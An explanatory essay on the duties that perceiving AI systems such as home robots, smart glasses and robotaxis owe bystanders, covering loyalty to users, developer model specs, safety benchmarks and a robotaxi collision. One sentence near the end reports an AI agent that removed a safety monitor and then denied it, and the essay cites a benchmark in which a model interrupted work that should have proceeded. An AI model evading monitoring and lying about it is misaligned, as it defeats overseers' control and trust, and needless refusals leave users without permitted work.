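# What AI systems that see owe to people and animals who are not their users

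## Who the bystanders are and what a machine that sees can do

A perceiving system is an AI system that interprets images, video, sound or other sensor data from its surroundings. Examples include smart glasses, home robots, robotaxis, security robots and assistants that read photographs. Each follows the instructions of a user, but its sensors also pick up bystanders, the other people and animals in range, many of whom never chose to have it there. The ethical question is what these systems, or the people behind them, owe to bystanders. The duties in question are not to injure or expose them, to help them when they are in danger, and sometimes to report harm against them, even when the user wants something else.

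Suppose a home robot is folding the laundry, as instructed, while its owner has friends over. Its camera shows the friends' toddler in the garden, walking towards the swimming pool. The gate in the pool fence is open. No adult is looking that way, and nobody has told the robot anything about children or pools.

Robots for this kind of housework exist. ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) covered one that, according to its maker, loads washers and folds towels. In San Francisco, the startup Tau Robotics sends humanoid robots to clean the homes of selected applicants for $30 an hour. Maxam's *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (2026) reports that a person at a central location operates each robot with help from AI. In those homes, the operator might see the toddler too.

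### Users, deployers and bystanders

The user is the person whose instructions the system follows. Here that is the robot's owner, and in other cases it is the wearer of the glasses or the rider in the robotaxi. The deployer is the company or body that puts the system into service and sets its rules. The deployer is often also the maker, though a hospital can deploy a robot that another company built. A bystander is a person or animal that the system perceives or affects but that does not use or control it. The toddler, her parents on the terrace and the owner's dog are all bystanders, whatever moral standing dogs turn out to have.

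People move in and out of these roles. A pedestrian is a bystander to every robotaxi on the street until she hails one, and she becomes a bystander again when she gets out. If the toddler's father asks the robot for a towel, he is a user during that request, though he still cannot change a setting or find out where the video goes. Saqib, He and colleagues (2025), in *Bystander Privacy in Smart Homes*, reviewed 63 papers and found people sorted into owners, primary users, secondary users, incidental users and non-users of a device. They note that the same person can hold different roles towards the same device at different times. The bystanders they list include guests, nannies, delivery people, tenants, children, neighbours and victims of domestic abuse who live with the abuser.

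Saqib and colleagues count as a bystander anyone whom a device affects and who has no active control over its privacy settings or data collection. This definition is wider than the one above, and usefully so, because someone can use a device without controlling what it records. Bookert, Almousa and Anwar (2022), in *Inclusive Privacy Design for Older Adults Living in Ambient Assisted Living*, describe an adult child who sets up a monitored home for an older parent. The child explains that the home can detect falls and track medication, but not which devices do it. The parent uses the system all day, but when it comes to being recorded, she is in much the same position as the friends who visit for her weekly game night. A teenager whose parents track his comings and goings through a smart door lock is in a similar position, since he uses the lock that monitors him. The same person can therefore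 be a user for duties about instructions and a bystander for duties about recording.

HRI Value Compass' *Privacy*, a web page on values in human-robot interaction, describes consent as spread across users, bystanders and the institutions that deploy a robot. A classroom robot that works with a small group of children also has the other children in range of its sensors, and the school made the decision for all of them.

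Robotics researchers call people in this position incidentally co-present persons, or InCoPs. The term comes from *The Forgotten in HRI*, a January 2020 call for papers for a workshop at a human-robot interaction (HRI) conference. In it, Rosenthal-von der Pütten (2020) and three co-organisers argued that a field built on laboratory studies had neglected people who "do not deliberately seek an interaction with a robot". Field researchers took up the term. *Incidental encounters with robots* (2022) covers more than three hundred such encounters in a public outdoor space. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) describes bystanders who end up helping a robot that needs assistance, and *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes children who discovered they could play with a robot's sensors.

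The term depends on intention, so it is narrower than "bystander". A live-in nanny who works under a camera every day is not there by coincidence. The smart-home literature fits her better. *Privacy perceptions and designs of bystanders in smart homes*, by Yao, Basdeo and colleagues, starts from the fact that bystanders are neither the owners nor the primary users of the devices.

### From sensing to acting

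A system that sees can help or harm a bystander through five linked steps: sensing, interpreting, storing, sharing and acting. *For You, Not for Everyone* (Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, 2026) adopts the distinction between sensing, interpretation and sharing from earlier work. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (Liu, Acs and Biczók, 2025) gives an example in which a video doorbell films pedestrians and stores the footage in the vendor's cloud, the vendor shares flagged clips with a subcontractor, and the owner posts one to a community group. Robots add the last step, acting, because they can move.

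A machine can wrong a pedestrian just by sensing them, because the pedestrian gets no notice and has no say. But a machine also has to sense someone before it can help them, so a robot that keeps its camera fixed on towels will do nothing for a toddler who needs help.

AI systems often fail to help because they misinterpret what they see. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, tests models on scenes based on injury reports from American emergency departments. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the most likely injury, rate its severity and judge the effect of a proposed action, in this case telling the grandmother. On written scenes, the leading models of September 2025 named the injury correctly 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse on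 short generated videos, with a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. For the videos, models also had to identify the last moment when someone could still prevent the injury, which bears directly on the pool. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were within 0.75 seconds of the human raters' on average. In *HomeSafeBench* (2025), where models explore simulated homes and report hazards, they did far worse than humans, mainly because they failed to recognise the hazards.

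Newer models still have this difficulty. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tested sixteen models that act as robots' "brains" on 1,632 tasks. An answer counted as fully right only if the model picked the right kind of response, identified the actual hazard and proposed a workable next step. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the sixteen, did this in 56.1% of tasks with a single image and 61.5% of tasks with a sequence of images. A robot may also recognize that the child is in danger and still respond ineffectively. In the sequences that called for safeguards, GPT-6 Astra's handling failed in 27.1% of the cases where it had got both the kind of response and the hazard right.

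Storing and sharing footage threaten the pedestrian in the clip, but they can also protect people. Saqib and colleagues point out that automatic deletion can destroy evidence that a victim of abuse needs later, and an alarm can't reach anyone without sharing. Limiting sharing can also conflict with recognising danger. Jindal and colleagues found that the smaller, faster models suited to running on the device generally scored lower than the large ones. If that gap persists, a robot that keeps its video inside the house to protect guests' privacy will be worse at recognising danger.

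A machine can respond to a bystander without physically intervening. Nilgar and colleagues built a robot language tutor that scanned the room before it criticised a learner. If it detected another person, it turned its body and screen away and showed the criticism silently, since the bystander might otherwise learn too much about the learner. The 20 learners who used this version rated its awareness of privacy at 5.84 out of 7, compared with 3.36 from the 20 whose tutor spoke the criticism aloud. The robot processed the camera frames locally and deleted the learner's face and pose profile after the task, so a system can notice a bystander without keeping a record of anyone.

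### The possible responses

If the system has correctly identified a small child, an open gate, water and no adult watching, its options are roughly these, from least to most intrusive.

1. Ignore the scene and go on folding.
2. Tell the user.
3. Decline the task, or stop it.
4. Speak to the bystander, here the child or her parents.
5. Physically stop or block the child, for instance by closing the gate.
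6. Call a human operator, who then looks into the garden through the robot's camera.
7. Call emergency services.
8. Report to an authority, such as a child-protection agency.

The order is approximate. Closing a gate is milder than letting a stranger look at the guests, while seizing a toddler's arm is more drastic than either. The mildest response that would help is not always near the top of the list. Refusing to fold laundry does nothing for this child, though refusing a task matters when the task itself is the danger. A report to an agency would come too late to prevent a drowning and makes sense only for a pattern of neglect.

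Physical intervention also depends on whether the system can account for the limits of its own body. Jindal and colleagues gave models a list of a robot's limits (for example, no objects over 20 kg) and asked them to point to things in a picture that the robot could safely handle. The models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Models with such error rates are poorly suited to catching a running child, though pushing a gate shut is less demanding.

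Some existing products already use a graded response, a series of actions from mild to drastic in which the more intrusive ones need stronger evidence. In the monitored homes that Bookert and colleagues describe, a system that detects a fall may first ask the resident whether it was a false alarm. If the fall is confirmed, the system can then alert emergency contacts and emergency personnel.

Cui and colleagues use a different list of six responses: proceed, refuse, ask for clarification, proceed under constraints, recover from a failure, or escalate to a human. Several overlap with the options above, but this list starts from the robot's task. "Proceed" is correct when the task is admissible and can go ahead safely. Read literally, that could mean the robot in the pool scene should carry on folding towels, because the task is admissible and nothing the robot is doing endangers the child.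 A generous reading of "escalate" might cover warning the parents, but none of the six is defined by what a third person needs. Adding such a response would risk more needless interruptions. Claude Opus 5.5 already chose something other than "proceed" in 49.2% of the single-image tasks where proceeding was right, and people soon stop listening to a robot that keeps interrupting for no reason.

### Negative and positive duties

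The gap in that list follows an old distinction in ethics between negative duties, which are duties not to do harm, and positive duties, which are duties to give help. If the robot opened the pool gate on its way to the washing line and left it open, a negative duty applies. If a guest left it open, any duty the robot has to step in is positive.

Many moral philosophers, and the common law, treat negative duties as stricter than positive ones. Enough inconvenience can excuse people from helping a child out of a pool, but it can't excuse pushing the child in. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes alone, reject the distinction because the child drowns either way. The dispute matters less here because many who keep the distinction still accept a duty of easy rescue, which requires saving someone from serious harm when doing so is only a small inconvenience, as interrupting the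 laundry would be.

The line between harming and failing to help also blurs more often for machines than for human passers-by. If the parents relaxed because the owner told them the robot keeps an eye on the garden, and it then stays silent, the child is worse off than with no robot, and the silence starts to look like a harm. If an engineer writes a filter that discards everything outside the laundry basket, the robot merely fails to help, but the engineer chose that failure in advance and on purpose. Helping one bystander can also breach a negative duty to another, as when live video brings an operator to the toddler's aid but exposes everyone on the terrace.

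### Who bears the duty

People can easily agree that the robot ought to warn the parents and still mean quite different things by it.

Some hold that the duty is the machine's own. The robot may be the only party with the relevant information while there is still time, since its engineers have never heard of this child. It can distinguish danger from safety and change its behaviour accordingly, and on this view the capacity to respond to reasons is what makes something a bearer of duties. Critics reply that a bearer of duties must also be able to understand why a drowning matters and to answer for letting it happen, and a robot cannot pay damages or, as far as anyone knows, feel guilt. They also worry that if the duty belongs to the machine, companies can easily blame it. That worry is weaker than it looks, because a duty of the robot's would not cancel anyone else's.

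The other view treats the robot as a device, like a smoke alarm, and places the whole duty on the people who act through it: its maker, its deployer and its user. They made the choices, and they can change the design or compensate the family. This view fits the law and ordinary practice better, but it makes it hard to tell which of these people is responsible. Liu and colleagues read the privacy policies of 20 video doorbell and smart camera brands. Vendors that acknowledged bystanders did so only in disclaimers that shifted responsibility for recording them to the device's owner, who knows little about what the device does with the footage. If duties of rescue are handled the same way, each party will be able to claim that another is responsible.

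A remote operator makes one part of this simpler. A Tau employee who sees the toddler on a screen has ordinary human duties, which don't depend on a theory of machine agency. But the parents on the terrace cannot tell whether software or a distant employee is steering.

The two views give different meanings to the phrase "the system ought to". On the first, the robot itself has the obligation, and it does wrong if it registers the danger and keeps folding. On the second, the phrase is shorthand for several human obligations. The maker ought to train and test the robot so that it warns people in scenes like this one, the deployer ought to keep that behaviour switched on, and the user ought not to disable it. Both camps can still agree on what the robot should do when the toddler nears the gate, and the phrase needs to express only that shared judgement. They disagree about cases where everyone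 has taken proper care and the robot goes on folding anyway. The first view holds that the robot has done wrong, while on the second there may have been only an accident, and a question about who should pay for it.

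## Loyalty to the user and where it stops

Suppose the owner of the laundry robot creates the danger at the pool. He is tired of the spring-loaded gate closing on him while he carries drinks to his guests, so he tells the robot to wedge it open. The toddler is on the lawn, ten metres away. The robot's maker may well owe that child something, but the instruction comes from the man who paid for the robot.

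*Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, a 2017 paper on human-robot interaction by Arnold and Scheutz, asks whether a robot works for the person in front of it, whoever bought it or the larger community. There are three main answers. On the instrument view, the system is a tool, and only its user is responsible for how it affects bystanders. On the professional view, it resembles a lawyer or a building contractor, whose duties to other people limit their loyalty to a client. On the impartial view, it should weigh everyone's interests equally, including its owner's.

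### The instrument view

The argument has four premises.

1. To owe a bystander something, an agent must be able to answer for failing her.
2. A robot cannot answer for anything.
3. The user can answer, and it was the user who brought the robot into the garden and gave it its tasks.
4. Control and responsibility should stay together, so the machine should add no purposes of its own to the user's.

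The conclusion is that the robot should do as its user tells it, and the user should answer to bystanders for the result. The first three premises imply only that the user is responsible. A maker could build a robot that owes nobody anything and still won't wedge open pool gates, so the case for obedience depends on the fourth premise. That premise has some force, because a man who needs a robot arm to eat and dress is worse off if it sometimes refuses, and he can't plan around refusals he can't predict.

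The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American common law on people who act for others, classes computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) similarly called the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". But the same edition contained rules that no user could override, so OpenAI did not treat the assistant purely as an instrument of its users.

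The best objection is that people are usually responsible for what they knew about and could have prevented, and the user of a perceiving system often knows less than the machine has detected. The owner may be in the kitchen when the toddler reaches the gate, without knowing it. If the whole duty is his, the machine that detects the child has no responsibility to act. Bystanders are also badly placed to protect themselves. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court let bystanders injured by a defective car sue its maker, partly because buyers can inspect a product and choose a reputable manufacturer, while bystanders ordinarily can't.

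A defender of the instrument view can accept most of this. A good instrument informs its user, so the robot should tell the owner about the toddler, and after that he knows what he is doing. Makers can also fit guards, as they do on saws, and nobody thinks a saw with a guard has divided loyalties. This reply works for owners who are absent or careless, but it fails for an owner who hears the warning and wants the gate open anyway. If the guard stays on against his wishes, something other than his instructions governs the machine, and the defender has given up the fourth premise.

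### The professional view

Lawyers, estate agents and builders openly serve one side, and few people object. On the professional view, this is because people need helpers they can rely on. A client who expected her lawyer to give the other side's interests equal weight would tell the lawyer very little. Outsiders can reasonably accept this partiality, since they are clients themselves on other days, but no one would agree to a practice in which helpers injure strangers on request. On this view, an AI system should therefore follow its user even where a neutral observer would prefer something else, and stop where obedience would seriously wrong someone else.

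Agency law has roughly this structure. Under the *Restatement*, agents owe their principals loyalty and must follow their lawful instructions. But an agent who commits a tort, a civil wrong such as negligently injuring someone, is liable to the victim even if the principal ordered it. A van driver who runs a red light on his boss's orders and injures someone is still liable, though the victim can often sue the boss too.

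An agent is liable to a third party only for breaching a duty the agent personally owes that party, and doing a job badly for the principal isn't enough by itself. A human servant who wedges the gate open near a toddler has probably breached such a duty, but one who notices that somebody else has wedged it open and says nothing usually has not. Agency law therefore mostly supplies duties not to cause harm.

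A lawyer must keep a client's confidences but may not help the client commit a crime or fraud. Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct* also allows a lawyer to reveal a confidence to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". The commentary gives the example of a client who has accidentally discharged toxic waste into a town's water supply. The model rule doesn't require the lawyer to disclose this, but some states do.

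An older case shows that loyalty to a client can put a stranger's life at risk when no such exception applies. In *Spaulding v. Zimmerman* (1962), the defence lawyers in a road-accident case learned from their own medical expert that the injured young man had an aneurysm that could kill him. His own doctors had missed it. The lawyers settled the claim without telling him, and he found out only at a later medical check. Minnesota's supreme court set the settlement aside but accepted that the lawyers may have had no duty to tell him. An assistant that reads medical images or watches a room could easily end up in the same position, knowing something that a non-user needs to know but the user would rather not disclose.

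The comparison with professionals is weakest on accountability. A lawyer can lose her licence, and she works under rules written by a body independent of her clients. The company that sells an AI system writes the system's limits, and its income comes from users. Bystanders are also worse placed than the other side in a lawsuit, who can hire their own lawyer. Arnold and Scheutz write that the professional boundaries therapists develop offer some guidance for robots, but that a robot has no personal or professional interests to settle, and its capacity for unseen surveillance may distort what people expect of it.

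Someone who holds the professional view can reply that the limits should then come from outside the company. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design AI agents to refuse to break a core set of laws, even when their principals order them to. They argue that the law can give AI systems duties without giving them rights. They fear an "AI henchman", an agent loyal enough to commit crimes that a human employee would balk at. The proposal would give bystanders minimum protections, against assault and stalking for example, that neither the owner nor the deployer could weaken. But it would leave a large gap. Under the no-duty rule, a stranger need not help a person in danger, so a robot that followed the law perfectly could often keep working while a child drowned.

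### The impartial view

1. An injury to one person matters as much as the same injury to another. Owning a robot doesn't make someone's life worth more.
2. Humans may favour their friends and clients because they have relationships to maintain and limited attention to divide. Machines have these reasons weakly or not at all.
3. A machine's choice is in effect a policy, because the same software makes the same choice in a great many homes.

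On these premises, makers should give their systems whichever policy does the most good for everyone it affects. Refusing to wedge pool gates open near toddlers would easily meet this standard, since it slightly inconveniences some owners and saves some children's lives.

The impartial view also seems far too demanding. If the robot must weigh everyone's interests equally, perhaps it should abandon the laundry and help the frail neighbour, who needs it more. Few people would buy such a robot, so it would help few bystanders. The robot would also act on its own estimates of everyone's interests, and the needless interruptions in Cui and colleagues' tests suggest that those estimates would often be poor.

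Impartialists usually answer that impartiality should govern the choice of rules, and that those rules can permit some loyalty. Everyone may be better off if robots mostly serve their owners than if they leave their work to do good elsewhere. This is a strong reply, but it brings the impartial view close to the professional one. The two views still differ on where the limits of loyalty come from. The professional view starts from existing law and professional practice, which require little help for strangers. An impartialist can say that the law's rule on rescue is a bad rule for machines, because a robot can interrupt its work with almost no loss.

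Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) take a position between these two in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a Google DeepMind report. They describe alignment as a relationship among four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned when it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense, such as the user over society, the developer over the user, or society over the user. The word "disproportionately" leaves room for an assistant that mostly takes its user's side.

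The account fits bystanders less well than it appears to. Under it, a toddler on a lawn counts only as part of "society", along with voters, markets and the information ecosystem. Society has regulators to represent it, and a small harm to one person barely changes the total for society as a whole. An assistant could balance the interests of its user and society fairly and still treat a person in front of its camera badly.

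### What developers tell their models

Anthropic comes closest to the professional view. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should follow and on whose behalf it acts, from people whose interests Claude should only take into account. The principals are Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and users. If Claude translates for someone, the other person in the conversation is not a principal. If it negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party but not represent that party's interests.

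For conflicts with third parties, Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but "won't violate safety codes that protect others". The same sentence also asks Claude to act in whatever way is "most beneficial", which sounds impartial. These two standards can conflict. A contractor who follows the safety code may still build an ugly extension that blocks the neighbours' light because the client wants it, but a contractor who always did what was most beneficial would sometimes refuse.

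Claude should weigh many factors, including how likely and how severe the harm is, whether it can be undone, how many people it affects, whether they consented, how vulnerable they are, and whether Claude causes the harm directly or helps a human who does. Claude should also hold actions that nobody asked for to a higher standard than instructed ones. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a financial adviser, who is more culpable for moving a client's money into bad investments on his own initiative than for doing so on the client's orders.

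Almost every item in the list weighs against wedging the gate open. The possible harm is death, the victim is very young, she has not consented, and the robot would create the hazard directly. The higher standard for uninstructed actions matters in a different case, where the owner has left the gate open and the robot shuts it unasked. Shutting a gate is fairly harmless, but a rule that makes a system more cautious about acting on its own initiative will tend to make it more cautious about rescue too.

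Some protections in the constitution reach bystanders only through the user. Whatever an operator instructs, Claude should refer users to emergency services when there is a risk to human life. That life could be a bystander's, but the referral goes to the user, so it doesn't help if the user is the threat. An operator's instructions also lose their priority over a user's wishes if following them would significantly harm third parties, so a company can't simply instruct the model to disregard the toddler's safety. Askell and colleagues wrote the constitution for general-access models and note that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A model that controls a robot might be one of those.

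In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI ranked instructions by authority in a chain of command, with its own root rules at the top, then system rules, the developer's instructions, the user's, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. The root rules were mostly prohibitions, including one on causing direct physical harm to people. The chain doesn't include bystanders. Instructions in images or quoted text carry no authority unless someone higher up delegates it, so a sign that reads "no filming" doesn't bind the system, and presumably neither does a stranger who calls "turn that thing off" within range of its microphone. Anthropic has a similar rule that Claude should treat such instructions as information.

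A robot should not obey every passer-by, because it would then be easy to hijack with a poster or a shout. But what a passer-by says can still change what the robot ought to do. "Stop, you're hurting me" is strong evidence of an injury, and the robot can act on it without granting the speaker any authority.

Two other provisions in the 2025 edition affect bystanders. The model was to default to inaction when two root rules conflicted, which is a sensible precaution against doing damage but doesn't help someone who is already in danger. OpenAI also committed to protecting people's privacy "in their interactions with AI". That may not cover someone filmed by a pair of glasses from across the street, who isn't interacting with AI in any ordinary sense.

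OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover. The new edition has five values: faithfulness to human intent (the foundation), harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes considering the circumstances of "those affected" and following relevant social and professional norms. Both phrases extend to people who aren't users, and the second also fits the professional view.

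The chain of command stayed largely the same. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He reports that the company's red lines are unchanged, but that the stated purpose of root rules now puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on exposing private information. OpenAI also moved the principle on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted this change, although a Claude model judged that it made no practical difference.

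*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI keeps firm limits where people need protection and leaves most other rules as defaults. This change matters for bystanders because their injuries are nearly always side effects. An owner who asks a robot to carry out the drinks has no wish to endanger anybody. The remaining firm limits should still stop the robot from creating a serious hazard. The owner can probably waive only protections against smaller harms, such as noise, mess and inconvenience to his guests.

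Mowshowitz sums up OpenAI's approach to foolish requests as warning the human and then letting them go ahead. The passage he quotes concerns a user who might later regret an angry email. This deference is right when the user will bear most of the harm, but not in the pool case, where the owner's decision puts the toddler at risk. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about hard cases. The documents describe intended behaviour, and Constantin notes that OpenAI admits its models do not fully follow the Spec, and that a week earlier the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

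### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmark

Google DeepMind's *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) used language models to propose tasks for a fleet of office robots and screened the proposals against a short "robot constitution". The constitution's first rule, modelled on Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, was that a robot may not injure a human being. It left out Asimov's ban on letting a human come to harm through inaction. Another rule barred tasks involving humans or animals. These were reasonable choices for a research fleet with limited abilities, but they protect bystanders only by having the robots avoid them.

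Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) took the idea further in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They built the first ASIMOV benchmark by using AI models to generate many undesirable situations from images captured by robots and hospital reports of injuries. A model then judged whether an action was acceptable in its setting, and the researchers compared its answers with those of human raters. They also had models write constitutions from the images and revise the rules after considering cases in which a rule would give a bad result. With the best generated constitution, the model agreed with the human raters 84.3% of the time, more often than with constitutions written by people or with no constitution.

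The result suggests that detailed rules drawn from real scenes are more useful to a robot than a few broad principles. It is less relevant to loyalty, because a model can score well by recognising that an open gate near a toddler is undesirable and still give in when its owner says "do it anyway". The tests by Jindal and colleagues, from the second version of ASIMOV, don't measure this either. A test of loyalty would need to include a user who pushes back.

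### What people want from other people's machines

The best-known evidence on public attitudes comes from self-driving cars. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys with 1,928 American participants. In one, a car could either kill ten pedestrians or sacrifice its single passenger, and 76% of respondents thought sacrificing the passenger was more moral. When only one pedestrian would be saved, approval fell to 23%, so respondents were counting lives rather than giving pedestrians priority as such.

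Respondents answered differently when asked what they would buy. In a survey that asked people to imagine riding with a family member, the median likelihood of buying a car that protected its passengers was 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 19 for a car that would sacrifice them for the greater number. Respondents were also less willing to buy a self-driving car if the law required such sacrifices, putting their likelihood at 21 with such a law and 59 without one. Bonnefon and his co-authors concluded that if self-driving cars are safer overall, a rule that favours pedestrians could lead to more deaths by slowing adoption of the cars.

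The surveys were about hypothetical choices in rare and extreme accidents, and people who say they wouldn't buy something sometimes do. Still, people endorse an impartial machine when it belongs to someone else and want a loyal one for themselves. This is evidence that the market won't protect bystanders, since they don't buy the product. It is weaker evidence against protecting them in ordinary cases, because the surveys were about accepting one's own death, while an owner whose robot refuses to wedge a gate open only has to push it with his elbow.

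In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry reported twenty rules for automated driving. The ninth forbids choosing among victims by personal features such as age or sex. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, though it allows that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. Under the same rule, parties who take part in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who take no part in creating them.

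Suppose a car can save its three passengers only by swerving onto a pavement where a woman is walking. Swerving would save more lives, but the German rule forbids it because the passengers accepted the risks of the journey and benefited from it, while she did neither. The rule is less clear about a car that is already heading towards her and can avoid her only by hitting a wall. The commission clearly required that a car not sacrifice a bystander, but it did not clearly require that a car sacrifice its passengers to save one.

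The reasoning extends beyond cars. The owner chose to have a robot and enjoys the clean laundry, so he has a weaker complaint than his guests if something about the robot goes wrong. This justifies the professional view's limits without relying on what lawyers happen to do. It also explains why those limits can be strict even when more people are on the owner's side. But the German rule concerns risks that come with the machine, so it doesn't cover a case where a guest left the gate open and neither the robot nor its owner created the danger.

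### When the owner is the danger

In the wedge case, the instrument view allows the robot to tell the owner about the toddler but then requires it to obey. The warning would probably be enough, since few hosts would insist. If the owner does insist, he will be liable for what follows, but that does little to help the child. Under the professional and impartial views, the robot should refuse. They are clearly right here, because the child could die and refusing delays the owner by only a few seconds.

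Suppose instead that the owner wedges the gate open himself and tells the robot not to tell the parents, because he thinks they fuss. Agency law would let a human servant keep quiet. The lawyers' exception doesn't clearly cover this case, since a toddler near an open gate is far from "reasonably certain" to drown. But the threshold for lawyers is high because they hold secrets that clients gave them in trust, and an open gate in a garden full of guests isn't a secret. The robot can warn the parents without revealing anything about the owner that they couldn't see by turning round. The reasoning behind the professional view should therefore permit the warning, and an impartialist would require it.

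In a harder case, a man wearing smart glasses follows his former partner through a railway station and asks the glasses which exit the woman in the green coat took. The system's answer would itself give him the help he needs to harm her. The instrument view is at its worst here because it makes him solely responsible for her safety. Askell and colleagues would have Claude refuse to assist anyone who has clearly shown an intention to harm others, and a lawyer couldn't knowingly help him either.

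He may have shown nothing of the kind, though, since a husband who has lost his wife in the crowd would ask the same question in the same words. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine a thousand users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. Most of the thousand men are harmless. But a harmless husband can ring his wife, so a refusal does him little harm, while an answer could seriously harm the woman in the green coat. A policy of not tracking named or described strangers for a user looks right here, even though most of the people it frustrates are innocent.

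A strict impartialist might go further and send him to the wrong exit. The constitution rules this out, since Claude should "basically never" lie to anyone it interacts with, though it may decline to answer without giving its reasons. That seems the better policy, because the system often can't tell a stalker from an innocent husband, and a false answer would send the husband the wrong way too. Users who knew the system might lie to them would also have reason to doubt every warning it gave. It is harder to say whether the glasses should also alert the woman. The closest human rules differ, since many therapists have a duty to warn, while lawyers are mostly allowed to warn but not required to.

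A robot can mistake a harmless owner for a dangerous one. Arnold and Scheutz imagine a child who pushes a home robot in frustration during a clapping game. A parent angrily yanks the child away, and the robot, recognising the child's distress, puts a game on its screen and invites the child onto its warm lap. On the instrument view, the robot should not do this unless the parent wants it to. A simple impartial calculation might favour it, since the child is upset and the lap is comforting. But the robot has come between a parent and a child on the evidence of one rough gesture. Arnold and Scheutz suggest that a robot may sometimes do better to pull back and let people or institutions represent the competing interests directly. That is good advice when a parent has yanked a child's arm, provided someone else is there to represent those interests.

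Whatever the limits of a robot's loyalty, its owner can still switch it off. OpenAI wants its models to support attempts to shut them down, with good reason, because a machine that resisted shutdown whenever it thought badly of its owner would be dangerous to everyone. A client can likewise dismiss a lawyer at any time, but the lawyer still knows what the client told her and may still speak up to save a life. A robot can't warn anyone once it is switched off, so it has to give any warning before then.

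## Not injuring the people nearby

Pedestrians have no say in how a passing robotaxi drives. Its maker and deployer owe them reasonable care, the basic standard of negligence law, which requires sensible precautions against foreseeable injuries. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank, Judge Learned Hand expressed this standard as a formula. Omitting a precaution is careless when its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the size of the resulting loss (L), or B < P × L.

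Suppose a robotaxi is about to pass 300 feet of stopped cars outside a school. Passing them at 10 mph instead of 17 mph takes about eight seconds longer. Say those eight seconds are worth five cents to the rider, and a child's death counts as a loss of $13 million, roughly the figure the US Department of Transportation uses for any death. Slowing down is then worth it if it prevents at least one death in 260 million such trips. This calculation leaves out the delay to drivers behind, but also every injury short of death.

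Hand's formula gives a loss the same weight no matter who suffers it. George Fletcher argued in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) that it also matters whether people expose one another to similar risks. Two drivers on the same road endanger each other about equally, and both get to use the road in return. A pedestrian poses almost no danger to a robotaxi and gains nothing from the rider's trip, so she has the stronger complaint if it injures her, as she does under the German rule on bystanders.

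Pedestrians benefit if robotaxis drive better than people. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that in 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had. That is a good reason to allow the cars on the road, but it doesn't excuse an avoidable injury, any more than a surgeon's excellent record excuses leaving a swab in a patient.

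The law sometimes protects passengers more than bystanders. California requires companies that carry paying passengers to use "utmost care" for them, while drivers owe people on the pavement only ordinary care. The bystander's claim is stronger in another way, because a passenger can accept a risk to himself but nobody can accept one on a bystander's behalf.

This is why a user's wish to hurry doesn't lower the standard. Tesla's driver-assistance software has offered a speed profile called "Hurry" and, since October 2025, a faster one called "Mad Max", though a human driver has to supervise both. A rider who is late for a flight might like the same option in a robotaxi, but a human taxi driver who hits someone can't defend himself by pointing to his passenger's flight. The rider's lateness does seem to count in his favor under Hand's formula, since it makes every second of delay matter more,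 but the eight seconds would have to be worth an implausible amount to change the result outside a school. If the rider is having a heart attack, he needs an ambulance, which has a siren to warn people and a crew to treat him.

### Slowing for a child who is still hidden

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and drove on with no one inside. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes what happened next. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road, passing in front of that car and behind a large SUV. The robotaxi was going 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor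 injuries.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. In the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same position would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so it has more than five times as much at 14 mph as at 6 mph. If the model is right, the car's quick braking probably spared her a much worse injury.

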